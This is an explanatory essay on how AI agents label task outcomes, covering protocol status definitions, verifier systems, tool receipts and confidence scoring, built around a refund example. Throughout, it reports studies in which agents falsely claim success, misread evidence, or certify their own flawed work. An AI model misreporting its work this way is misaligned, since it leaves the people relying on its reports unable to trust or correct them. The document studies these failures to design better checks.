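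Google Cloud defines "completed" as having finished successfully and, for its data agents, only as finished. Neither definition includes observing the resulting state. The sample agent in Ghumare's guide shows how a developer might set the state. It marks the task as working, calls the function that does the work, attaches the returned text and marks the task as completed with the message "Done!" This is harmless in a sample that only returns a greeting, but a refund agent built the same way would mark its task as completed after the timeout if the function returned some text.

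"Unspecified" means that the state of the task is unknown or indeterminate, as Google Cloud defines it, so it doesn't cover a task that has ended with an unknown outcome. Ghumare explains that the value exists because the message format needs an entry for zero. After the refund call times out, the agent's task may clearly have ended even though it is still uncertain where the money is.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lists five states for the Tasks extension: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed. Here "completed" is broader still, covering any tool call that returned a result, even one the tool flagged as an error. "Failed" is only for errors in the protocol's exchange of messages, such as a malformed request. If the payment system rejects the refund and the tool reports the rejection in the normal way, the task's status is "completed". A program has to check the error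 flag in the result to detect that the refund was rejected.

The request is complete in the sense that the server received it, processed it and has an answer ready. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) presents the rule as a clearer separation between protocol errors and task errors. The rule arrived with the July 2026 revision. In the earlier version, documented in Model Context Protocol's *Enum McpTaskStatus*, a result with the error flag counted as "failed". The same rejected refund can therefore be labelled "completed" or "failed" depending on which version the software uses, and a program written for the older one could mistake rejections for successes after an upgrade.

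A refund with an unknown outcome could end up under several of these states. The task is "completed" if the tool reports the timeout as an error result, but "failed" if the timeout causes a protocol error. A server may also mark a task as failed once the task's permitted lifetime has passed, although the payment may have gone through. If the caller cancels, the server only has to acknowledge the request and may still finish the task, so an acknowledged cancellation is not evidence that the refund didn't happen.

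| Label | Nearest Agent2Agent state | Nearest Model Context Protocol state |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Completed, with no confirmation required | Completed, with no confirmation required |
| Attempted and believed successful | None | None |
| Outcome unknown | None | None |
| Failed | Failed | Completed with an error flag, or failed |
| Not attempted | Rejected, although the agent may decide this after starting | None |
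| Partly done | None | None |

An agent that has sent the email but has no confirmation must choose a status from these lists, and "completed" is the closest fit. That label could mislead, but both protocols leave room for more detail. An Agent2Agent task can carry a message, extra data and structured results, and a Model Context Protocol task returns whatever result the tool produces. A developer could include the three-row record of the order, refund and email there, but the two sides would have to agree on its format, and a recipient that reads only the standard state would miss it.

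A task marked "completed" can't later be changed to "failed", even if the email bounces the next morning, because "completed" is a final state in both protocols. Ghumare notes that an Agent2Agent server must return an error if anyone sends a message to a task that has ended, so the correction has to be sent separately.

The extension also leaves a version of the refund problem unsolved in the protocol itself. The caller tracks a task using an identifier that the server creates and sends in its first reply. TinyFish's *MCP's new Tasks primitive formalizes the handoff problem*, which discusses the earlier version, points out that a caller that loses this reply can't retry without risking a duplicate. The server still creates the identifier in the July 2026 revision. According to Vaswani, the revision also removed the method for listing tasks, so the caller can't search for the lost task. An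 idempotency key in the refund request would prevent a double payment, but the tool's developer has to provide it.

### What products record

Companies that sell agent software have had to define their own status labels, and some acknowledge the labels' limits. Gleap, whose agents handle customer support, records a run as "resolved" when the agent did the job and finished. On its help page, the company warns that this means the agent believed it was done, and that a run in which the agent confidently answers the wrong question also counts as resolved. It advises customers to read a few resolved runs now and then.

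Gleap's "resolved" label covers both "completed" and "attempted and believed successful" and doesn't show which applies. A manager's count of resolved runs may therefore include some that the agent only believed had succeeded. For other runs, Gleap has separate outcomes for handing the work to a person, errors, reaching a spending limit and running out of permitted steps. Its stated reason is that a run that hit its spending limit needs a higher limit or a narrower task, while an error often comes from something like an expired password.

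How an agent labels running out of steps matters most when another program acts on the label. *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work*, by the agent-toolkit maker ConnectOnion, describes four jobs that were to run in sequence overnight. The first agent used up its permitted steps and printed "Task incomplete", but its program ended with exit code zero, which by convention means success. The scheduling software treated the first job as finished, so it started the other three without the work they depended on, and the log looked healthy by morning.

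ConnectOnion kept the partial result, since it was useful and the agent could resume from it, but changed how a run reports its outcome. The outcome is now "natural" if the agent stopped by itself, "max_iterations" if it reached its iteration limit, or "error". Only "natural" gives exit code zero. Scheduling software can therefore halt or resume the work without interpreting an English sentence.

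"Natural" is a better label than "success", which Anthropic's agent loop uses for the same kind of ending, because it describes how the run stopped without implying that the work is good. A recipient can use a label for the run's ending to identify agents that were cut off, but still needs a label for each effect to identify agents that stopped too soon or claimed too much.

### How many labels to have

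If the only labels are "done" and "not done", the agent has to choose one of them for the email, and it will probably mark the refund "not done", so somebody will issue it again. Each further label prevents an error of this kind, but it also adds a distinction that agents can get wrong and a case that every receiving program must handle.

Programs that can't handle a status label tend to merge it with another. Corti's *Task lifecycle* describes an example in one healthcare company's agents, which have two interfaces. One interface has separate labels for tasks that the agent rejected and tasks that are waiting for someone to sign in. The other labels both "failed" and puts the explanation in a text message. A waiting task can resume once somebody signs in, but a program that reads only the second interface's label will treat it as failed.

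A sensible rule is to give two cases separate labels only if the recipient would respond to them differently. "Failed" and "outcome unknown" clearly need separate labels, because the recipient can retry a failed action but should check an unknown outcome first or retry with an idempotency key. "Completed" and "attempted and believed successful" need separate labels when the action matters enough for someone to check it. A routine newsletter may not, so merging the two labels there would lose little. Spending limits and step limits can share a label in a report to a customer, who can't change either, but should have separate labels in the operator's log.

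If a system must merge labels, treating an unknown outcome as a failure risks a duplicate payment, and treating it as a success risks leaving a customer unpaid. Merging "attempted and believed successful" into "outcome unknown" leads to some unnecessary checks, but this is usually the least harmful of the three mistakes.

### One label per task or per action

A single label for the whole customer-service task would have to cover a confirmed cancellation, an email that was probably sent and a refund that may or may not have gone through. "Completed" is false, and "outcome unknown" omits what the agent established about the order. "Partly done" implies that some part did not happen, which nobody knows. Later steps of a process often still need a single value. A rule can derive one from the separate labels, which cannot be recovered from that value.

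A workable unit to label is the effect, meaning each thing the recipient asked for plus anything else the agent changed in an outside system. Recipients would not care about most of the individual actions. The invented run has three labels but at least four tool calls, because the order lookup is evidence for the cancellation's label and doesn't get its own. If the agent had also closed the customer's account, which nobody requested, that would need a separate label.

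An effect can be divided further, with a status for each part. The mail standard requires a status for every recipient of a message, so an email to a customer and their accountant can be reported as delivered to one and failed for the other. The division should stop where the reader of the report would no longer treat the parts differently.

### The objection that agents will always hedge

The label "attempted and believed successful" is safe for an agent to use because it is almost never false, requires no checking, and brings little blame if the action turns out to have failed. If an agent used it for everything, its reports would be accurate but nearly useless, because the recipient would have to check every action or would soon learn to read the label as "done" and check none of them. A company that penalises only false claims of completion gives agents a reason to report this way.

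One answer is to make the agent choose a reason from a short list whenever it uses the label. The tools might offer no way to see the result, the check might have failed, the effect might take time to appear, or the check might not be worth doing. The agent could truthfully give the first reason for the email, since none of its tools show what reached the customer. It could not give that reason for the cancellation, because it had a tool for looking up orders. The easiest way to fill in the report is then to look up the order and write "completed".

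The last reason on the list is the easiest to abuse, because an agent can describe almost any check as too costly. A company can limit its use by deciding in advance which actions, such as refunds, always need a check. Agents may also invent reasons, as the misleading file reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests suggest. But a program can compare "no tool available" with the list of tools the agent had, and "the check failed" with the calls in the transcript. It can't test "believed successful" this way when the agent gives no reason.

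## Who sets the status: the agent, the tool or a separate checker

A status label can be no more reliable than the evidence available to whatever sets it. In the invented order example, the agent itself could write "completed" beside the refund, the refund tool could supply the status, or a separate program could look up the refund and fill in the status.

### What counts as confirmation

The label "completed" requires confirmation from a check that happens after the action, observes the resulting state and can reveal a failure. Agents often rely on evidence that fails one of these conditions. For example, an agent checks too early if it looks up a refund before a step that could undo it.

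Agents sometimes create, save or send something and then declare the task complete without checking that the result persisted. This is common enough that *DevicesWorld* (2026), a set of tests for agents whose tasks span several devices, gives it its own category.

| Source of the status | What it can establish about the refund | What it can establish about the email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | Nothing beyond what the agent saw, which was a timeout | Nothing beyond what the agent saw, which was the server's acceptance |
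| The tool's return value | A definite reply shows whether the payment system accepted the request, but a timeout shows nothing either way | The mail server accepted the message |
| A read-back of the resulting state | Whether a $120 refund exists for this order, and whether it is pending or settled | Whether a failure notice has arrived, but not whether the customer saw the message |
| An independent checker | The same, without relying on the agent to pick the right record or read it correctly | The same, and whether the address matches the customer's current record |

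### The agent's word

Agents often claim success when the evidence they have shows failure. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh model, given only the final camera images the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

Advani measured false success in two simulated settings where a program could compare the agent's claim with the resulting state. In the first, tau2-bench, simulated customers ask an agent for help with airline bookings, retail orders or telecom problems. Agents from eight model families made 9,876 attempts, of which 1,730 failed.

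Advani labeled the failed runs by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A failed run with only a claim was a false success, one with only an admission was an honest failure, and one with both or neither was ambiguous. A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

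| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, % of failures | Honest failure, % of failures | Ambiguous, % of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

False success made up 45–47% of failures in two domains and 3% in the third. It occurred in about 6% of all runs. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model wrote long passages of reasoning before answering, but used them to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

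In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and can see whether the problem is fixed, so the customer is likely to object immediately to a false claim. Advani offers this as a hypothesis to explain the 3%. If it is right, it would be a strong argument for giving a second party access to the resulting state. But Advani had only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more than what the customer can see. Running the same tasks with and without the customer's view would be a proper test.

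The second setting, AppWorld, is closer to the structured reports discussed here. Agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, then write "success" or "fail" in a status field. Separate tests check the apps afterwards. The agents had four different designs and used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Two of the designs wrote a status 2,602 times, always "success". Advani excluded them because a status that never varies gives the recipient no information. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they marked 75.8% of their failed runs with an explicit status (1,425 of 1,879) as "success".

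A recipient sees reports from successful runs as well as failed ones, so it is more useful to know how often each status value was wrong. Advani's counts imply that about 71% of the 2,014 "success" entries from these two designs were false, while all 454 "fail" entries were correct. The rates may be very different for current models, but a company can easily repeat the first check by counting how often its own agents report a failure.

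### Judges that read the transcript

A second language model can read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with five kinds of instruction and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The best judge score on tau2-bench was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judge the full list of task requirements didn't improve on this. Judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. In AppWorld, where judges were given only a list of the agent's calls and had to tell false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.54. They treated long sequences of calls as a sign of success, even if none of the calls changed anything.

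Simple classifiers did better. They learn which words or tool calls tend to appear in false successes. On tasks not in their training data, they scored 0.83–0.85 on tau2-bench and up to 0.95 on AppWorld. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, they scored no more than 0.70 on average.

If a company reviewed the 10% of tau2-bench runs that the classifier rated most suspicious, it would catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the reviewed runs would be false alarms. Advani's comparison of this 72% with the best judge's 13% is unfair, because the published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs would have caught little more than a fifth of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share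 of false successes, so the classifier's advantage on that measure is still valid.

The judges' scores may not hold for newer models either, since FaithDetector detected most unfaithful claims using only transcripts. Neither a classifier nor a judge can set the refund's status, though, because a classifier recognises transcripts that resemble past false successes, and a judge can at best notice that the refund call timed out.

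### What a tool's reply establishes

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, separate a tool's response from its effect and list four ways in which the two can come apart:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the request may have taken effect, but the reply never arrives.
- **Delayed visibility:** the action worked, but a lookup soon afterwards returns the old state.
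- **Partial success:** only some of the intended changes took effect, and the tool may still return success.
- **Stale conflict:** someone else changed the record after the agent last read it, so the action fails.

A tool can also return a wrong result that looks normal. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) gives the example of a saved error page returned as if it were content. The paper's monitor learns rules from normal results, such as that a price is always positive, and warns the agent when a result breaks one. In tests with deliberately corrupted results, the warnings raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain disappeared when the warnings no longer listed other tools to try, so detecting a bad result did not help by itself.

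Such rules would catch a refund reply with a negative amount, but not a well-formed reply about a refund that never happened. Detection also fell to 46% for types of fault that the learned rules didn't cover.

An agent can also misreport a tool's correct reply. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software around the agent issue a signed receipt for every tool call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a digital fingerprint of the input and output. A program can then detect when the agent claims five results but the receipt records three, or when the agent reports a call that has no receipt. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) goes further and links each claim in an answer to the exact passage and logged events that support it, but it relies on the logging software being trustworthy.

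In the order example, a receipt would prove that the refund call timed out and that the mail server accepted the email, so the word "refunded" would conflict with it. But the receipt can't show whether the refund went through, because it records the tool's response and not what the call did.

### Reading the state back

To learn the effect, somebody has to look. Mansoor and colleagues put this job in a program that surrounds the tool. The program has a test for each action and can only read, so repeating the test is harmless. For the refund, it would work as follows:

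1. The program sends the refund request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a definite success or failure, the program passes it on.
3. If the call times out, the program waits and then looks for the refund. The test returns true, false or unknown.
4. If the test returns true, the program reports success. If it returns unknown, the program waits and looks again.
5. If it returns false, the program sends the request again with the same key.

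The test has to cover everything the action was meant to achieve. In one task, an invoice row may exist but lack required fields, so a test that checked only for the row would accept incomplete work. Someone must also write a test for each kind of action, because a program can't infer the intended effect from the call alone. In 300 simulated runs, the method greatly reduced duplicate actions while task success stayed about the same.

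When the procedure runs out of attempts without an answer, it returns "failure", so the agent has no indication that the outcome was unknown. Someone who reads the agent's report might then issue the refund by hand. The program should return "unknown" instead, and the report should include that status and the key.

Requiring agents to measure their work before they report completion can make their reports much more accurate. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tests this with agents that produce computer-aided designs. When measuring was optional, agents claimed completion in 153 of 156 attempts (98.1%), and 64.1% of those claims were correct. When it was required, they claimed completion in 80.8% of attempts, and 96.0% of the claims were correct. The number of correct claims also rose, from about 98 to 121, which suggests that agents used the measurements to fix their designs and did not just become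 more cautious.

Checking each action can miss a failed task, because every action can succeed while the task as a whole fails. For example, an agent can make three successful tool calls and still refund the wrong order. *RUIBench* tested a system that told agents when an individual robot action had failed, and the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

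#### The agent that logged itself out

An agent can also look in the right place and misread what it finds. A browser agent running on the model Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website, which replaces its "Login" link with "Logout" once a visitor has signed in. The agent logged in and correctly noted that the "Logout" link meant the login had worked. It then clicked that link, which logged it out. When the "Login" link reappeared, the agent cited it as proof that it had logged in.

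After its third step, the agent had valid confirmation. Its fourth step undid the result, so that confirmation no longer applied. Its final look at the page also counted as confirmation in the sense used here, because it came after the action and could show failure. It did show failure, but the agent concluded that it had succeeded.

The agent falsely reported success in 34 of 89 runs, and no error message appeared. The tester found the failures with a program that checked whether the final page contained a "Logout" link, a condition the tester had set before the runs and hidden from the agent. After the tester added three harmless links at the top of the page, the failure did not occur in 26 further runs, but probably only because "Logout" was no longer where the agent tended to click.

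Two precautions would have prevented the false report. The check should come after the last action that could affect the result, and someone should decide beforehand which observation counts as success. A program can then compare the page with that condition without reinterpreting a "Login" link.

### Tying each claim to its evidence

Fixed conditions are harder to write for open-ended work, where some requirements need judgment. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a checker called Sauron for such tasks. It can search both the transcript and the resulting state, and it accepts a claim only after tracing it to a source. In their main example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. One requirement is that the stored savings goal is $20,000. Sauron handles it in five steps:

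1. **Claim:** a language model acting as investigator searches the records and states one fact, that the stored goal is $20,000.
2. **Evidence type:** the investigator chooses one of twelve types. This one is a value in the resulting state. Others include the presence of a tool call, the order of two events, and a conflict between the transcript and the state.
3. **Locator:** the investigator gives the exact place where the evidence is, here the "goal" entry for the house fund in the budget data.
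4. **Check:** a separate part of the system fetches the content from that place. A program compares exact values. If the claim needs interpretation, another model call judges it, seeing only the claim and the fetched content.
5. **Receipt:** once the accepted claims support a verdict, the system saves the verdict with those claims and their locations.

The agent in this example replied that it had updated the report. But the saved report listed Amazon spending as $1,147, while the account data in the transcript listed it as $1,832.48. Sauron could detect the conflict only because it read both the saved report and the transcript.

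For the refund, the claim would be that the payment system holds a $120 refund for this order, and the locator would point to that refund's record. If the record didn't exist, the check would have nothing to fetch, and Sauron would reject the claim. For the email, the transcript could support the claim that the mail server accepted the message, but there would be no record to cite for the claim that the customer was notified.

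Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 human-graded requirements from 100 simulated personal-assistant runs. F1 combines the share of unmet requirements that a checker finds with the share of its objections that are correct. The next-best checker, Gandalf, scored 0.92. Sauron cost about $3 per run, and runs averaged 26 requirements each. Removing the transcript lowered its F1 by 0.15, while removing the formal check of individual claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Access to the right evidence therefore improved F1 more than the formal check did, although the receipts still let a person audit the verdict.

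Sanayei and colleagues also built 637 pairs of runs, in which one run had an artificial fault and the other did not. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. It caught every silent write failure, in which the agent's action leaves the state unchanged, without a false alarm. Two other checkers given the full transcript flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. One of them could also inspect the state, so having both the transcript and the state was not enough unless the checker compared them.

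Sauron has only two verdicts, "met" and "unmet". If it runs out of time or searches, it marks the remaining requirements "unmet" and adds a note that evidence is missing. A recipient who skips the note could think a refund failed when Sauron had not checked it.

### Checkers that control the status

The agent can still write "completed" if a checker only comments afterwards. Two systems from 2026 take that decision away from it.

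*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate desktop software. The system keeps a list of requirements, each marked "pending", "verified" or "reverted" (also called "invalidated" in the paper). The agent can propose that a requirement is met, but only a separate verifier can change its status. The verifier may run a read-only test, such as searching a file or reading a spreadsheet cell. If no test gives an answer, it judges from what is on the screen.

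In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It claimed to be done after filling in eight. The verifier rejected the claim, and the agent continued until it had entered all 21.

The "reverted" status is useful because later actions can undo a requirement that was already met. When the browser agent logged itself out, the login requirement should have changed from "verified" to "reverted". That change happens only if the verifier checks again. The errors that Wu and colleagues found included failures to notice that later actions had undone earlier progress.

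*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate procedure that produces a certificate. One model writes the acceptance criteria from the task description and basic information about the starting state, without seeing the agent's account or its result. Other models propose tests, run them and review the findings. An ordinary program then computes the verdict, so no model can directly award a pass.

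The certificate separates "record" evidence, which comes from the agent's logged tool calls, from "world" evidence, which comes from the delivered result. Record evidence can't satisfy a requirement about the result, and a final outcome with only record evidence remains "unverified". Under this rule, a refund tool's success message alone could not make the refund "verified".

| | StructAgent | Agent-as-a-Verifier |
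|---|---|---|
| Statuses | Pending, verified, reverted | Verified, supported, partial, unverified, refuted |
| Weaker evidence of success | The verifier may accept what the screen shows | "Supported" marks a result that rests partly on limited evidence |
| No test can settle the matter | Stays pending, like work that nobody has started | "Partial" if every other required test passed |
| Evidence of failure | Reverted | Refuted, with an example of the failure where possible |

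The five verdicts give a recipient more of the information they need. "Supported" and "partial" both indicate that something remains unconfirmed, whereas StructAgent's "pending" can mean either that an email probably arrived or that the agent has not sent it.

#### Results

StructAgent raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, from 31.6% to 62.2%. The stronger MiniMax-M3 improved less, from 75.2% to 78.9%. These gains come from the whole system, which also changes how the agent plans, remembers and uses tools.

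A separate test evaluated the verifier alone on 354 completed runs. It recognised 81% of the true successes, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. But the published scores imply that roughly 28% of the runs it accepted as done had failed, about the same as for the screenshot version. The verifier's own tests mostly helped it recognise good work that a screenshot didn't show. Wu and colleagues also examined 83 failed runs and attributed 30% of them to the verifier.

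Sun and colleagues first used certificates to choose among five recorded attempts at each programming or system task. In the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, their method picked a passing attempt 30 times. A method that used the same model to score attempts did so 24 times. A task counted as a success if a passing attempt was among those tied for first place, which may favour a method that gives only a few broad verdicts.

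They then gave an agent the checker's objections while it worked:

| Task set | Agent alone | Agent with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming and system tasks) | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Sun and colleagues ran the agent once on each task under each condition. The agent took about ten times as long with the checker, and they did not test an agent without the checker that had the same extra computation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more time and more attempts.

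### What checking costs

The agent confirmed the cancellation with a simple read-back, which took one extra call, and the refund would need only one or two. A full certificate takes much longer. In the tests on recorded attempts, an agent took about three minutes and spent $0.02 on a task, while certifying the result took tens of minutes. That might be worthwhile before releasing software, but not for a $120 refund that a program can look up by reference number.

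Delay is harder to avoid, since some effects take time to appear. If the agent checks for a refund too soon, it may read an outdated copy of the payment records that doesn't show it. The test then returns "false" for a refund that went through, and if the agent retries, only an idempotency key prevents a second refund. An agent that can't wait should report "attempted and believed successful" and leave the label to be updated by a program that runs later.

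An agent's tools can't always show whether an action had its intended effect. In the order example, no tool shows whether the customer read the email, so an independent checker with the same tools would know no more than the agent. The company could ask the customer to confirm, but that would require another message and a wait. Without confirmation, the label has to stay below "completed".

#### Checkers that share the agent's error

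A check adds little if it rests on the same mistake as the work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes agents that had to construct their own criterion for success because they had no access to the real one. One agent was designing a circuit that produced images. It compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the circuit's output, found no difference and declared the images identical. The grader, which had the real reference image, rejected the result. The study counts 35 reports in which agents certified their own work in this way and concludes that checking can't replace a supplied criterion.

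A separate checker can repeat the agent's error too. In one task that Sun and colleagues examined, an agent had to rank documents by similarity and return the fifth, but it ranked them wrongly. The checker marked the result "verified" because it matched the agent's own recorded ranking. A stronger model in the checker's role did not assume that the ranking was right and gave only "partial". In another task, the stronger model did not fix the error, because both models verified data against a database that the agent itself had repaired, which was the wrong reference to check against.

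Checks written by people can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines the programs that grade simulated robot tasks. Some give credit when the robot has not followed the instruction, and some withhold credit when it has. In one programming task, the official tests passed the code, but the checker found a failing example after trying 4,083 inputs. The certificate contained that example.

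A checker for a refund should take the order number and the amount from the customer's request and the company's order records, not from the agent's report. If the agent refunded $120 on the wrong order and gave the checker that order's number, the checker would find a genuine $120 refund and mark the task "completed".

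## What a confidence score states and how it is scored

An agent that can't confirm an effect can still estimate the probability that it happened. The label "attempted and believed successful", which suits the email in the order example, can mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty. A confidence score is more precise, but a recipient can use it only if the field names the event it refers to, and a company can judge the scores only by comparing many of them with what happened.

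### Probability of what?

Suppose the agent writes 0.8 beside the refund. The number could refer to any of four events.

| Event | What 0.8 beside the refund means | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| This step is correct | An 80% chance that requesting a $120 refund was the right thing to do at that point | The customer's request and the refund policy |
| This action took effect | An 80% chance that the payment system holds a $120 refund for this order | The payment record |
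| This claim is true | An 80% chance that the sentence in the report is true as worded | Whatever the sentence refers to |
| The whole task will succeed | An 80% chance that the order is cancelled, the refund goes through and the customer receives the email | All three outcomes |

These probabilities can differ widely within one run. Requesting the refund was almost certainly the right step, so that step could score 0.98 even though the call timed out. A claim's score, like a status label, depends on its wording. "I requested the refund" is certain because the transcript shows the request, but the transcript doesn't establish that "the customer has been refunded". If 0.8 refers to the whole task, the refund must have at least an 80% chance of having succeeded, because the task can't succeed without it.

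In a final report, a confidence score is usually most useful when it gives the probability of the effect, because the recipient will act on that. A field named "confidence" doesn't specify which event the score refers to, so a clearer label would be "Probability that a $120 refund for this order exists at the time of the report".

The event a score should refer to depends on how the score will be used. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains agents to state after each action how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. He chose this because long tasks have many valid routes, which makes it hard to define whether a single step is correct. Such a score could help someone decide whether to let an agent continue, but not which of three finished actions to check.

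When an agent gives its score also matters. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had research agents give a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its score fell from 70 to 55 over four searches, then rose to 95 once it had found him. The early scores reflected lines of search that the agent soon dropped, so they predicted the outcome poorly.

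#### Combining the parts

A recipient who wants one number for the whole task might multiply the separate scores. In the invented record, these are 0.99 for the cancellation, 0.50 for the refund and 0.70 for the email, which gives about 0.35. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's success this way. A language model breaks "the agent accomplished its task" into claims that must all hold, a model scores each one, and the method multiplies the scores.

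Multiplication is exact only if the outcomes are independent, which King and colleagues assume as an approximation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose two steps each succeed only if the same coin lands heads. Each has a 0.5 probability of success, so the product is 0.25, but both succeed half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, each score of 0.5 is still correct, but the two steps never succeed together. The three scores for the order are compatible with any overall chance of success from 0.19 to 0.50.

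### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Three measures are common. In the formulas, *c* is the score on a report, *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and *N* is the number of reports.

- **Calibration error** = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share true − average score|. The sum runs over groups of reports with similar scores, and *n* is the number of reports in a group. Zero is best.
- **Brier score** = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)². This is the average squared distance between the score and what happened. Zero is best, and an agent that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.
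- **AUROC** = (pairs ranked correctly + half the tied pairs) / all pairs. Each pair has one true report and one false one, and the ranking is correct if the true report has the higher score. One is best, and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose three agents each make ten reports that a refund went through, and six of each agent's reports are true.

| Agent | Scores | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
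| A | Five at 0.9 (three true), five at 0.6 (three true) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| B | Ten at 0.6 (six true) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | Five at 0.9 (all true), five at 0.2 (one true) | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.92 |

Agent A's reports scored 0.9 are true only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.3. They make up half of its reports and the other half has no gap, so its calibration error is 0.15. Agent C's six true and four false reports form 24 true-false pairs. C ranks 20 of them correctly and ties on the other four, which count as half each, so its AUROC is 22/24.

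Agent B is perfectly calibrated, because it always gives 0.6 and 60% of its reports are true. But its scores are useless for deciding which refunds to check, since false reports get the same score as true ones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that a weather forecast based only on the historical record for a date is calibrated by construction but often too spread out to be informative. Agent C is slightly less well calibrated than B, but someone who checks only the five reports it scored at 0.2 will find all four missing refunds.

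One method that King and colleagues tested gave results like agent B's. It used the probability that a second language model assigned to the agent's final action. The scores looked well calibrated, but they ranked successful runs above failed ones little better than chance.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to split it into three parts: a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for separating true reports from false ones, and a constant set by the share of reports that are true. Here the constant is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. B has no penalty or credit, so it scores 0.24. A has a penalty of 0.045 and no credit. C has a penalty of 0.005 and a credit of 0.16.

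Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If the company knows from past reports that A is right 60% of the time when it reports 0.9, it can replace 0.9 with 0.6. That makes A's scores the same as B's, but the company still can't tell from them which of A's reports are false.

#### Comparing agents fairly

Ten reports are far too few to test calibration. If an agent always gave a score of 0.6, and each of its reports really had a 60% chance of being true, its calibration error over ten reports would still average about 0.12 by chance.

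Calibration error also depends on how the reports are grouped. Suppose an agent gives five reports a confidence of 0.8 and another five 0.4, and three in each set are true. Scoring each set separately gives an error of 0.2. Scoring all ten together gives zero, because the overconfidence in the first set cancels out the underconfidence in the second. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method looks best.

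A Brier score depends on how predictable the tasks are, so Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters directly only on the same cases. An agent that handles easy refunds, of which 95% succeed, can report 0.95 every time and get a Brier score of 0.0475. That beats agent C's score, even though the refund agent's confidence doesn't show which refunds are more likely to fail. One remedy is to measure how much an agent's Brier score improves on the score it would get by always reporting the average success rate. Agent C improves on it by 65%, and the refund agent doesn't improve on it at all.

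### Why the true probability is the best report

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and a worse one by reporting anything else. The Brier score has this property, which takes only a line to show. If an event has probability *p* and the agent reports *c*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

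The last term doesn't depend on the reported confidence. The term before it is zero when *c* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If a refund has a 60% chance of having gone through, reporting 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.33.

If the company penalized the distance between the score and the outcome instead of the square of that distance, the agent would do best by claiming certainty whenever success was more likely than not. For the same refund, reporting 0.6 would bring an average penalty of 0.48, while reporting 1 would bring only 0.40.

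The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. The penalty is −ln *c* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *c*) if it doesn't, so it has no upper limit for a confident error. For a false claim given a confidence of 0.999, the logarithmic penalty is about 6.9, while the Brier penalty is just under 1.

#### When it stops being the best report

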